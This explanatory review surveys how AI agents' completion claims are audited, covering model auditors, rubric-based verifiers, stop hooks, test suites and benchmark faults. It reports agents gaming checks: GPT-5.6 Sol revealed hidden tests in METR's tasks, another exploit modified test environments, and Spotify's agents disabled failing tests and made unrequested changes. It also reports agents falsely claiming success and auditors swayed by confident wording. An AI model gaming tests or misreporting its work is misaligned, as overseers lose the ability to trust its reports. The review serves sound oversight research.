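These models are now two years old. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models on 516 recorded runs of 155 tasks in web search, file and database work, and office programs. An auditor without tools read the recorded run. An auditor with tools could search the web in the search tasks. In the other tasks, it could explore the final state, which Shi and colleagues rebuilt by replaying the agent's actions in order.

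The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of accepted runs that actually succeeded with the share of successful runs that the auditor accepted. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 100.

| Auditor's model | F1 without tools | F1 with tools |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| GPT-5-mini, low reasoning effort | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.8 | not tested |
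| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | not tested |

Shi and colleagues tested two models with and without tools, and tools raised both scores by about 13 points. With tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 outscored every model that worked without them, but GPT-5-mini still scored below Gemini 3 Pro, which only read. More reasoning did not substitute for inspecting the work. GPT-5-mini scored higher at medium effort than at low, but its score fell at high effort, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did no better when it reasoned at length before answering.

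The benefit also varied by task. For GPT-5-mini, it was 31 points on presentations and 24 on text documents, but only 2 on databases. This is probably because a database agent's transcript already contains its query results, while an auditor can tell little from a log of mouse clicks about how the finished slide looks.

F1 doesn't show how often the auditors accepted failed work. If half the runs in a set succeeded, an auditor that accepted every run would score 67. GPT-5-mini with tools scored 67.5 on files and 67.3 on databases, in sets that Shi and colleagues describe as balanced. Those scores don't prove that it accepted every run, because very different combinations of acceptance rates for successful and failed runs can produce the same F1.

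### How the Universal Verifier examines a run

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) do report error rates of both kinds in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. Their Universal Verifier audits agents that operate websites. It works from the recorded screenshots, the list of actions and the agent's final answer, without opening the website itself. Most of this evidence is raw tool output in the ranking above. Like the inspection view, the verifier treats the agent's account as something to check, and it relies on the screenshots when they conflict with that account.

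The audit starts with a model writing a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, from the task alone, before any model sees the agent's run. When an earlier version wrote and scored the rubric in a single call, it tended to produce criteria that fitted what the agent had done. Early rubrics also included criteria that nobody had asked for. For example, one task was to find a live music event in Nashville and then songs by its artists on Spotify. The old rubric also gave points for the ticket price and for links to the event and songs, so the agent got 5 points out of 9 and failed. Under the improved rubric, it got 5 out of 6 and passed. Rosset and colleagues credit the rubric design with roughly half of their gains in agreement with humans.

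Criteria can be conditional. If a user asks for the price of a window seat on a direct flight, the criterion about the price counts only if such a flight exists. The rubric also doesn't penalize the same mistake twice. One agent had to find which member of two boy bands had the longest surname and then report that person's net worth. It lost points for picking Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth.

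Next, a model scores every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion, and the verifier closely analyzes only the most relevant ones for each. In a run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, this left ten. The verifier therefore has a good chance of finding an early screenshot that settles a criterion, which an auditor that looks only at the last few screenshots would miss.

The verifier scores the rubric once from the agent's actions alone and again with the screenshots, and a difference between the two scores may indicate an invented result. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved on a standard measure by 6.2%, but the figure in the research abstract open on its screen was 2.8%.

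The auditor judges process and outcome separately. The process score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the agent worked given the obstacles it met, and the outcome is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but then hits a login wall can score 1 for process and still fail on outcome. Only the outcome determines whether a completion claim is correct. In a loop, a good process score with a failed outcome would suggest that something is blocking the agent and that another round may not help.

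One pass checks only for side effects, because a rubric written in advance can't list everything an agent might do unasked. In one example, the user asked the agent to compare shipping costs for a car part at two shops, and the agent also put the part in the shopping cart. Rosset and colleagues assume that users would forgive a price rounded from $5.95 to $6 but not an unrequested action like this, so such an action nearly always makes the outcome a failure.

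### How often it accepts failed work

Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with two older designs. The evaluator from WebVoyager, a benchmark of web tasks, gives a model the screenshots and the agent's final answer in a single call. WebJudge extracts the key points of the task, then judges from the most relevant screenshots and the full list of actions, without the final answer. Neither uses a rubric with separate criteria.

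The test material, CUAVerifierBench, consists of 246 runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent. In-house experts labelled 140, and annotators hired through the company Browserbase labelled the other 106. Each pair of percentages in the table gives the true acceptance rate followed by the false acceptance rate, both for outcome. The discrimination figures are calculated from these rates.

| Design | Model | In-house set | Discrimination | Browserbase set | Discrimination |
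| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| WebVoyager's evaluator | GPT-4o (original) | 76% / 45% | 0.31 | 88% / 60% | 0.28 |
| WebVoyager's evaluator | GPT-5.2 | 56% / 10% | 0.46 | 82% / 28% | 0.54 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini (original) | 67% / 22% | 0.45 | 88% / 40% | 0.48 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 43% / 7% | 0.36 | 71% / 26% | 0.45 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 68% / 1% | 0.67 | 69% / 8% | 0.61 |

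The Universal Verifier accepted 1% to 8% of failed runs. With their original models, WebVoyager's evaluator accepted at least 45% and WebJudge at least 22%. But the Universal Verifier also rejected almost a third of the successful runs. Suppose again that 700 of 1,000 claims are true. At its Browserbase rates, the Universal Verifier would accept 507 claims, 95% of them true, and reject 217 true ones. The original WebJudge would accept 736 claims, 84% of them true, and reject 84 true ones. WebJudge could still be the better choice if a rejected agent might place the same order twice.

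With GPT-5.2, the older designs accepted fewer failed runs but also fewer successful ones, and WebJudge became slightly worse at telling the two apart. Rosset and colleagues go too far in concluding that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its architecture and not its model. WebVoyager's evaluator improved a good deal with the newer model and came fairly close to the Universal Verifier on the Browserbase set. In a separate comparison on the in-house set, the Universal Verifier accepted 36% of failed runs on GPT-4o, with a discrimination of 0.52, and none on GPT-5.2, with a discrimination of 0.72. Since WebVoyager's evaluator reached 0.31 on GPT-4o, the design and the model seem to have contributed about equally.

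There is also reason for some caution about the 1%. The published rates imply that the in-house set contained only about 60 failed runs. With so few, a true rate of several percent could easily produce this result. Rosset and colleagues had also used that set to measure their progress while developing the verifier.

The 8% figure has a different problem because it compares the Universal Verifier with human judgments made after the annotators saw its verdict and reasons. The Browserbase annotators had first judged each run on their own and could then change their minds. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.58 between the verifier and these later judgments. Two annotators agreed with each other at 0.53 to 0.57, so the verifier was said to agree with humans as well as humans agree among themselves. Against the annotators' initial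 judgments, the verifier's kappa was only 0.39. It still accepted just 5% of the runs they had called failures, but it also rejected 62% of those they had called successes.

Of the 34 outcome judgments that annotators changed, 31 went from success to failure. Some of these changes corrected oversights. One annotator had approved a search for the cheapest used Porsche that met certain conditions because the agent had set the filters correctly, then noticed a cheaper car in the results. In other cases, annotators may have been swayed by the Universal Verifier's confident and detailed argument, and the labels don't show which changes were which. Annotators didn't see arguments from the older designs, so the Browserbase comparison favours the Universal Verifier.

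Even so, the older evaluators' leniency has probably inflated some published success rates. On the WebVoyager benchmark, WebVoyager's own evaluator passed 74.6% of Fara-7B's runs, while the Universal Verifier passed 37.9%. For an agent running on GPT-5, they passed 90.6% and 71.0%, respectively. The true rates probably lie in between, because the Universal Verifier rejects many successful runs. WebVoyager's evaluator agreed with human annotators on 85.3% of 300 tasks when its developers first validated it, so high agreement on one set of runs doesn't guarantee high agreement on another.

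### When the freedom to look again is not enough

The Universal Verifier scores every screenshot against every criterion, while an auditor built as an agent chooses what to open. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the agent approach works on long recordings of computer use, with a median of 121 steps.

Professional annotators, not agents, made these recordings. They wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out both. Matching each recording with the other instruction in its pair created a failure that looks finished. In one example, the instruction is to make a logo with a triangle, but the person draws a pentagon, recolours it and exports it without any problems. The hardest part of the benchmark has 528 cases, 227 of them successes.

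Some auditors received the whole recording in one call, with the screenshots shrunk. Others worked inside a coding agent such as Codex and used its tools to choose which screenshots and actions to read. The table shows results on the hard cases for five models that Lù and colleagues tested both ways. It lists the true acceptance rate, then the false acceptance rate, then the discrimination calculated from the two.

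| Model | Whole recording in one call | Discrimination | With tools | Discrimination |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| GPT-5.5 | 56% / 19% | 0.37 | 72% / 10% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% / 15% | 0.55 | 66% / 10% | 0.55 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 94% / 39% | 0.55 | 75% / 35% | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 86% / 53% | 0.33 | 67% / 29% | 0.39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63% / 43% | 0.20 | 62% / 68% | −0.06 |

Tools raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the rates at which an auditor accepts successes and rejects failures, from 68.6% to 80.9%. They made no difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Qwen 3.6 27B's balanced accuracy fell from 77.6% to 70.4% with tools, mainly because it rejected more successful recordings.

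The choice of hard cases may have worked against auditors with tools, because Lù and colleagues picked cases that three open-weight models, all using tools, often got wrong. On the easier cases, though, GPT-5.5 again gained from tools (84.4% to 92.6%) and Qwen again lost a little (96.0% to 93.6%), while Gemma's collapse did not recur.

The results may be uneven partly because some auditors looked at so little. With tools, GPT-5.5 opened about 12 screenshots per recording on average, Qwen opened 6, and Gemma opened one, the minimum the prompt asked for. When Lù and colleagues gave an auditor only the instruction and the final screenshot, its balanced accuracy was 49.1%, no better than chance. The fresh auditor in RUIBench did well with final images, but the outcome was usually visible in them, whereas the last frame of a logo design task may not show whether the file was exported to the right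 folder.

Qwen's score also depended on the surrounding software. With the same prompt and recordings, it scored 71.6% in Codex and 51.2% in OpenHands. Switching from a single call to tools also changed image size and how much the model had to hold in context, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped GPT-5.5 or hurt Qwen.

You et al. found a similarly uneven pattern when they compared five auditors of this kind on three benchmarks. However, those benchmarks mostly test whether an auditor can predict which of two answers people prefer, not whether it can find missing evidence. Zhuge et al. had already noticed that more autonomy could make an auditor worse. Their auditor worked best without its planning module, which was unstable, and without its memory of earlier verdicts, because one wrong verdict led to others.

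Side effects were the hardest failures for every auditor in the main comparison to recognise. Of 232 recordings that reached the goal but did something harmful along the way, GPT-5.5 rejected and correctly classified 24%, and Claude Opus 4.7 12%. An auditor could also reject such a recording for the wrong reason, so these figures understate how many it stopped. But Claude Opus 4.7 accepted one recording in which the person had also posted a project update to a channel for all staff, which the instruction did not call for. The requested work was there, and checking it would not have revealed the extra message. This supports the Universal Verifier's separate search for side effects, though Rosset and colleagues did not measure how much that step contributes.

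AgentHorizon does not test the inspection view in its strongest form. Its auditors could reread a recording as often as they liked, but they couldn't open the finished logo file and count the sides of the shape. Shi and colleagues gave auditors the final state, and both models they tried improved. But two models are a small sample, and an auditor that opens the right file can still defer to a stated opinion, which is one reason auditors approve unfinished work.

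### The costs of inspection

Inspection takes time. In an evaluation by Zhuge and colleagues, the auditor that opened files took 118 minutes, while plain model calls took 11. The two methods cost almost the same, $30.58 and $29.63, because the plain calls included a lot of material that the other auditor could skip. The Universal Verifier needed 65 model calls to check a run with 47 screenshots, though most of them can run in parallel. In AgentHorizon, one audit with tools cost $0.40 for GPT-5.5, $0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $0.66 for Claude Opus 4.7. At GPT-5.5's price, a loop with ten audits would spend $4 on auditing alone, which is little for a day's programming work but far too much for answering a customer's question about a parcel.

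To inspect the finished work, the auditor also needs access to the systems that hold it. In Advani's airline and retail tasks, only the agent had access to the booking and order systems. An auditor that checks those systems needs its own account, which exposes the personal data of every customer whose records the account can open. If the agent works in someone's inbox, a second model has to read that person's mail. Auditing from the transcript instead exposes only the data that the agent already brought into it.

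Some final states are hard to audit because they are unpredictable or soon change. Shi and colleagues left out office tasks in which pop-up windows made the final state unpredictable, and search tasks about shopping or travel, where prices change daily. Their 13-point gain therefore comes from tasks that suit inspection. An auditor that looks immediately after the completion claim doesn't have to reconstruct the final state, but someone else may already have edited the shared document, or the last seat on the flight may have sold. If the task was to send an invoice, the auditor can look for it in the sent mail folder, but can't resend it to check whether the customer receives it.

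## The view that tests and other programs should decide

A good executable check, such as a test suite or a database query, gives the same answer whoever runs it, and an agent's confident report has no effect on the result. People who want such checks to decide whether a task is complete would write as much of the objective as possible into programs and ask a model only about the rest.

Model auditors can be inconsistent. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the model that scores answers in MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use. Its verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks when they gave it the same input twice, even at the setting meant to make its output repeatable. It rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47. Its instructions let numbers differ by up to 5%, yet it rejected numbers 4% off on 100 tasks and accepted numbers 6% off on 40. A few lines of code could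 apply the 5% rule without error, though no simple program could recognise the paraphrases. On Advani's customer-service transcripts, even simple statistical detectors outperformed the model auditors.

### A script that runs whenever the agent stops

In Claude Code, a hook is a command that the software runs at a fixed point in a session, and a stop hook runs each time the agent finishes responding. According to Anthropic's guide to hooks, the agent may stop if the command's exit code, the number a program returns when it ends, is 0. If the code is 2, the agent has to continue, and it receives whatever the command wrote to its error output as feedback.

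For the date task, the developer could write a script that runs the whole suite and, if any test fails, prints the names of the failures and returns 2. If the agent stops after running only its new test, the script finds the two older failures and the agent gets their names. The auditor in the goal command could only have prompted the agent to run the suite, but with the script, the agent doesn't control which command runs or when.

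It is easy to write a stop hook that lets the agent stop while tests are still failing. Claude Code treats most exit codes other than 0 and 2 as an error in the hook and lets the agent stop, unless the user has set failures to block. Many test programs return 1 when a test fails, so a hook that merely passes on their exit code would not block the agent. Claude Code also overrides a stop hook after it has blocked eight times in a row without the agent using a tool, and then ends the turn with a warning. To prevent such loops, Anthropic tells users to have the script check whether it has already sent the agent back, and to exit early if so. If a script follows this advice literally, it blocks only once, and the agent's second attempt to stop succeeds even if the tests still fail.

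The hook also runs when the agent stops only to ask the user a question. If the tests are failing, the script sends the agent back to work before the user can answer.

A stop hook can call a model instead of a script. One version makes a single model call, and another starts a second agent that can read files and use other tools for up to 50 turns. Anthropic describes the version with tools as experimental and recommends scripts for production work, although its own goal command relies on a model's verdict.

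### How Spotify combines programs with a model

Spotify's *Background Coding Agents*, a post from December 2025, describes agents that change code across thousands of software components without direct supervision. The company worries most about a change that passes the automated tests but does the wrong thing, because reviewers struggle to spot such errors across so many components. It considers an agent that produces nothing a minor annoyance.

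Before an agent can submit a change, Spotify's software runs every check that applies to the component. If the main folder contains a file called `pom.xml`, for example, the component uses the build tool Maven, so the Maven check runs. The agent can also call the checks while it works, through a single tool that hides what they do and how. They format, build and test the code, then return the most relevant error messages, or a very short message if all went well. With Claude Code, a stop hook runs the final checks before submission. If any check fails, the software doesn't submit the change.

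After the programs finish, a model compares the changed lines with the original request. Spotify added this auditor because some agents went beyond the request, for example by restructuring code or disabling tests that failed intermittently. A test suite can't catch an agent that disables a test, because the suite then passes.

Over thousands of sessions, the auditor vetoed about a quarter. The agent corrected its work in half of those, which leaves roughly one session in eight with an unresolved veto. The most common reason for a veto was that the agent had made changes outside the request. The programs alone would probably have let many of these changes through. However, Spotify had not yet evaluated the auditor, so nobody knows how many of its vetoes were right.

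### Tests that reject finished work

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives the code and a description of a problem, writes a fix without seeing the tests, and succeeds only if every test passes. OpenAI selected the problems in 2024 from a pool of 1,699 after three software engineers reviewed each one for faults.

SWE-bench Verified still contained many faulty tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in the tests or the description of 82 problems (59.4%).

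In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the solution that the description left open. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description didn't mention, so a correct fix without that function failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description left out. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had repaired three. A further 5.1% had other flaws.

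The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose to audit, which were ones a model often failed. Even if all the others were sound, 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems would be faulty, more than the 5% to 10% that the research organisation Epoch AI had estimated earlier. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

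Some of these faults would do less harm in a stop hook. An agent that saw the error about the missing function could add the function and try again, whereas in the benchmark the model can't see the tests and has only one attempt. Tests for features the user didn't request would cause a different problem, because the agent would have to build those features before it could stop.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, looked for similar errors in tasks on websites and desktop software. They took 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and sorted them by cause. An evaluator error means the agent did the task but the program rejected the result. A broken task is one the agent could not have completed, for instance because a website no longer worked.

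| Benchmark | What the program checks | Recorded failures | Agent failures | Evaluator errors | Broken tasks | Unclear |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| OSWorld | Final state of the computer | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | Answer text, web address and page content | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | Database records and fields | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
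| AssistantBench | Answer against a reference answer | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

About 15% of the recorded failures were not the agent's fault. WebArena's program rejected an agent's correct list of the five books a task required. An OSWorld task required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. WorkArena had no evaluator errors, which fits the idea that a program can check a database record more reliably than the wording of an answer. But with only 24 cases, its true error rate could exceed 10%.

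The labels required judgment. Two models labelled every attempt, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104, including all those on which the models disagreed. The labellers attributed between 7.7% (one of the models) and 20.2% (one of the human groups) of these harder cases to the evaluator or a broken task. Dong and colleagues also sampled only recorded failures, so their counts don't measure how often the same programs accepted unfinished work.

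### Passing the tests without doing the work

In June 2026, the research organisation METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The result depended mostly on how METR treated cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model submitted intermediate versions of its work that contained code to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

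| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement, and the highest is well beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable results. But all three estimates came from the same attempts at the same tasks, and they differ because METR looked beyond the scores. A completion audit that used only the tasks' tests would have accepted the cheating. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and it believes that the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often models cheat.

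Developers can close some of these loopholes. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that solved no tasks but scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. It worked because the tests ran in an environment that the agent or its code could modify. For the date task, a stop hook that runs the tests in the agent's working folder has the same weakness. A safer script would copy the agent's code to a clean environment and run it against a protected copy of the original tests.

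Tests can pass honest but incomplete work. Zhang and colleagues removed one block of changes at a time from the reference solutions in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with handwritten checks. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete solution still received full marks. In another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, a check searched the agent's script for five text patterns without running it. The check accepted a medical survival analysis in which random numbers had replaced the survival times.

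They also tested the checks in tau2-bench, the benchmark that supplied Advani's reference outcomes. In 24 of its airline tasks, the correct solution changes nothing in the database, so an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison. For 23 of these tasks, the benchmark has no other check that counts. If Advani's runs included such tasks, an agent could have falsely claimed to have looked something up and still been counted as successful. The true rate of false success in the airline domain may therefore be somewhat higher than the reported rate.

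Sometimes a change passes sound tests but still isn't what the project's maintainers want. In an earlier study, from March, METR (2026) found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the agent-written changes that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. According to the news site The Decoder, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. A rejected change may still count as finished if the objective was to fix the bug, but not if it was to write a fix that the maintainers would accept.

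### Letting a model write the check and a program apply it

Most everyday tasks come without tests, and tests take time to write. Zhang and colleagues propose a middle course in which a model reads the task and writes a program that checks whether the task is complete. The model still has to interpret the objective, but it does so before the agent starts work, so the agent's report can't influence the interpretation. A person can also read the program and correct it.

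A fixed check gives the same result each time it runs on unchanged work, so repeating it doesn't by itself make a wrong acceptance more likely. The risk grows when the agent changes its work after each rejection, because an incorrect version may happen to pass a faulty check.

Veritas adds three things to OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, to make it better at writing checks. The first is a list of the evidence the check will receive, such as the conversation and the database before and after the run. The second, for tasks where the check has access to what the agent said and did, is a searchable library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance, law and airline service. The third is a set of nine principles, which include rejecting work that only claims success, accepting correct work in an unexpected form, and making each comparison as loose as possible while still separating correct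 work from incorrect work. The software runs each new check and has the model rewrite it once if it crashes or accepts an attempt known to be wrong.

In one example, an agent has to verify a bank customer's identity before handling her request. Zhang and colleagues took a successful run and deleted the step that recorded the verification in the database, but left the conversation in which the customer gave her date of birth when the agent asked for it. Plain OpenCode's check accepted the date of birth as proof, while the Veritas check rejected the run because the database record was missing. An executable check can thus wrongly accept a run as easily as a model can if it looks for the right words instead of the result.

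#### How Veritas certifies its reference outcomes

To find out how good the generated checks were, Zhang and colleagues compared their verdicts with those of each benchmark's official check. Because official checks can be wrong, they first tested them on prepared attempts, including the reference solution, an attempt that did nothing, and near-misses with one step left out or one value slightly changed. They used a task only if it met these conditions:

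1. The official check accepts the reference solution.
2. It accepts some of the prepared attempts and rejects others, so it can't be a program that always gives the same verdict.
3. If one part of the check is missing, the verdict on at least one attempt shows it.
4. A person has examined every verdict that contradicts the expected one and decided whether the attempt or the check was at fault.
5. Three runs give the same verdicts.

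They applied all five conditions to tau2-bench and SWE-bench Verified, but only the first, second and fourth to Terminal-Bench and TB-Science, a similar benchmark for scientific work. Even if a task meets all five, its check may give the wrong result on an attempt that nobody thought to prepare.

#### How well the generated checks agree

The table compares Veritas with seven other coding agents that wrote checks for the same tasks, all using the model GLM-5.2. The scores are Cohen's kappa, with a missing verdict counted as an error.

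| Benchmark | Tasks | Veritas | Best of the seven others | Worst of the seven others |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| tau2-bench | 58 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 0.47 | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 39 | 0.55 | 0.47 | −0.20 |

Veritas came first on all four benchmarks, but by small margins. Zhang and colleagues ran most configurations only once, and when they repeated plain Claude Code on tau2-bench, its score changed by 0.08, more than Veritas's 0.06 lead over it. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, OpenAI's Codex did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks where they could compare the two. The large gaps between the best and worst agents are harder to explain by chance. Some of the agents often failed to deliver a working check.

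When the generated checks did give a verdict, they mostly erred by rejecting correct work. On Terminal-Bench, the checks from Veritas accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. They rejected 97% of the attempts that did nothing and 89% of those with missing or damaged output, so their discrimination between reference solutions and damaged ones was about 0.34. The Universal Verifier also rejected a good deal of finished work, but less than the Veritas checks did. A stop hook with a check like Veritas's would send the agent back to work on more than half of the tasks it had solved, and the agent might spoil a correct solution while trying to satisfy the check.

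Adding requirements to the checks can reduce agreement. Without the nine principles, the model wrote more requirements into its checks on tau2-bench, and agreement fell from 0.79 to 0.25. Most attempts in these experiments were artificial, such as an empty run or a damaged file, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real attempts may be harder to judge.

### Dividing an objective between a program and a judge

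Veritas tells the model to leave a requirement unchecked if the available evidence can't settle it. Someone then has to decide whether that requirement was met, and a user who sees only that the check passed won't know it was left out. It is safer to divide the objective before work starts and assign the part that programs can't check to a model or a person. The table divides four common objectives this way.

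| Objective | What a program can settle | What is left to judgment |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| All tests pass | The full suite passes on the final code, and the original tests are unchanged | Whether the tests cover what the user asked for, and whether the agent made changes nobody requested |
| A database migration is complete | Every record arrived, totals match, and new, rebuilt and recovered tables have the same indexes | Whether old fields kept their meaning, and whether the differences that remain are acceptable |
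| A report is accurate | Sums are correct, links work, and every quotation appears in its source | Whether the sources support the conclusions, and whether the report omits something important |
| A web page looks right | The page loads without errors, required elements are visible, and no text runs off the screen | Whether the layout is clear and matches what the client had in mind |

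## Why auditors approve unfinished work

When a language model judges the parts of an objective that no program can check, it may approve unfinished work for several reasons. It may mistake signs of completion, such as a confident closing message, for completion. It may lean towards approval regardless of what it reads, or defer to an opinion someone else has stated. It may also have the same blind spots as the agent, particularly if both run on the same model. The evidence is strongest for deference and weakest for shared blind spots.

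### Confident wording and other signs of completion

Advani tested five auditors from 2024 or 2025 (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) on 295 of the customer-service transcripts, split roughly equally among false successes, true successes and honest failures. Each auditor worked under five conditions. In three, it read the full transcript, the transcript without the agent's closing message, or only the customer's requests and the tool records. In the other two, it read the full transcript but had to answer a checklist or go through the conversation turn by turn before giving its verdict. Advani also gave three of the auditors the benchmark's specification, which lists the expected actions and which the agent never saw.

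The table gives the AUROC for telling true successes from false ones, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Auditor | Full transcript | Without closing message | Requests and tool records only | With full specification |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 | not tested |
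| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.55 | not tested |

No auditor exceeded 0.65 in any condition. The best scores with the checklist and the turn-by-turn review were 0.58 and 0.59.

Advani blames the agents' confident wording. Three auditors rated runs in which the agent claimed to have finished 0.27 to 0.36 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs in which it admitted failure, whatever the actual outcome. However, the two groups of runs differed in more than wording. An agent that transfers the customer to a human has usually not done the task, so an auditor is right to rate that run lower.

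In a small but more direct test, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the honest closing messages of failed runs so that they confidently claimed completion, leaving the tool calls unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as auditors, each changed their verdict on 11 of the 45 runs (24%).

Wording can't be the whole explanation, though. Removing the closing message helped four of the five auditors, but by less than 0.08, and they still did poorly when they saw none of the agent's messages. They apparently also had trouble working out from the tool records whether the task was done. (The experiment on auditor capability, further on, includes a randomised test of showing the closing message.)

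Advani also reports that auditors failed on AppWorld, where the agents wrote no closing message and the auditors saw only a list of calls to the apps. The best auditor scored 0.54, and Advani concludes that the auditors took long sequences of calls as a sign of completion. But this test compared false successes with honest failures. The task was unfinished in both, so an auditor that correctly rejected every run with the same confidence would score 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 0.27 and 0.37, which means it tended to rate the false successes as more likely to be complete than the honest failures. These scores don't measure how often it accepted either kind of run.

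### What a word-frequency classifier can find

For comparison, Advani trained simple classifiers on transcripts with known outcomes. They use the frequencies of words and word pairs and don't interpret the conversation. On tasks absent from the training data, one reached an AUROC of 0.83. That classifier takes about a millisecond per transcript, while a model auditor takes about four seconds.

Advani's detection rates for the classifier and the best auditor aren't comparable, because false successes were much more common in the auditor's test. If people review the 10% of transcripts that look most suspicious, Advani reports that the classifier would find 72% of the false successes and the best auditor 13%. The precision reported with these figures implies that false successes made up about 7% of runs in the classifier's test and about 45% in the auditor's. When 45% of runs are false successes,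 even a perfect auditor that flags 10% of runs can find only 22% of them.

The AUROC of 0.83 may also partly reflect the classifier's ability to recognise telecom conversations. Telecom supplied 44% of the true successes in Advani's corpus but only 2% of the false ones, so a classifier that did nothing but rate telecom conversations as safe would score about 0.71 on the whole corpus. The proportions in the classifier's test suggest that the test included telecom.

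Advani's classifiers scored only 0.66 to 0.70 when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new domain, the simplest classifier scored between 0.79 and 0.83. A company that knows the outcomes of its own conversations could therefore use a classifier as a low-cost way to choose which ones people review, though about half of the conversations it flags at the 10% level would be false alarms.

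Known outcomes can also improve the instructions a model auditor follows. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) had a program repeatedly rewrite an auditor's criteria and keep the versions that agreed best with the recorded outcomes. With these criteria, the auditor, a small model with 7 billion parameters, accepted 11.5% of failed customer-service runs, down from 17.3% with generic criteria. That is a third fewer, a difference of three runs, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half as many. The approach is sensible, but this experiment is too small to show that it works.

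### A general lean towards approval

Some auditors approve unfinished work even when they never read the agent's account of it. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) tested auditors that saw screenshots and a record of the agent's actions, but no text written by the agent. They judged about 1,300 runs by two agents on websites and desktop software. One agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other used UI-TARS-1.5, a model trained to operate graphical interfaces.

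All 14 auditor configurations erred towards approval. They accepted 80% to 96% of the successful runs, but also 22% to 66% of the failed ones. Andrade and colleagues call this tendency agreement bias. In one example, the user asked for the cheapest product of a certain kind. The auditor approved the run even though the agent had only searched for the product and put the first result in the cart, without sorting by price or checking out.

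They also tried a two-step remedy. The auditor first sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what a good attempt would involve. It then judges the run with that description available. This resembles the Universal Verifier's rule that the rubric must be written before looking at the agent's work. The table shows the true acceptance rate followed by the false acceptance rate for five of the auditors. Discrimination is calculated from these two rates.

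| Auditor | One step | Discrimination | Two steps | Discrimination |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 96% / 66% | 0.30 | 90% / 49% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% / 60% | 0.36 | 92% / 35% | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% / 45% | 0.49 | 88% / 24% | 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% / 36% | 0.54 | 87% / 22% | 0.65 |
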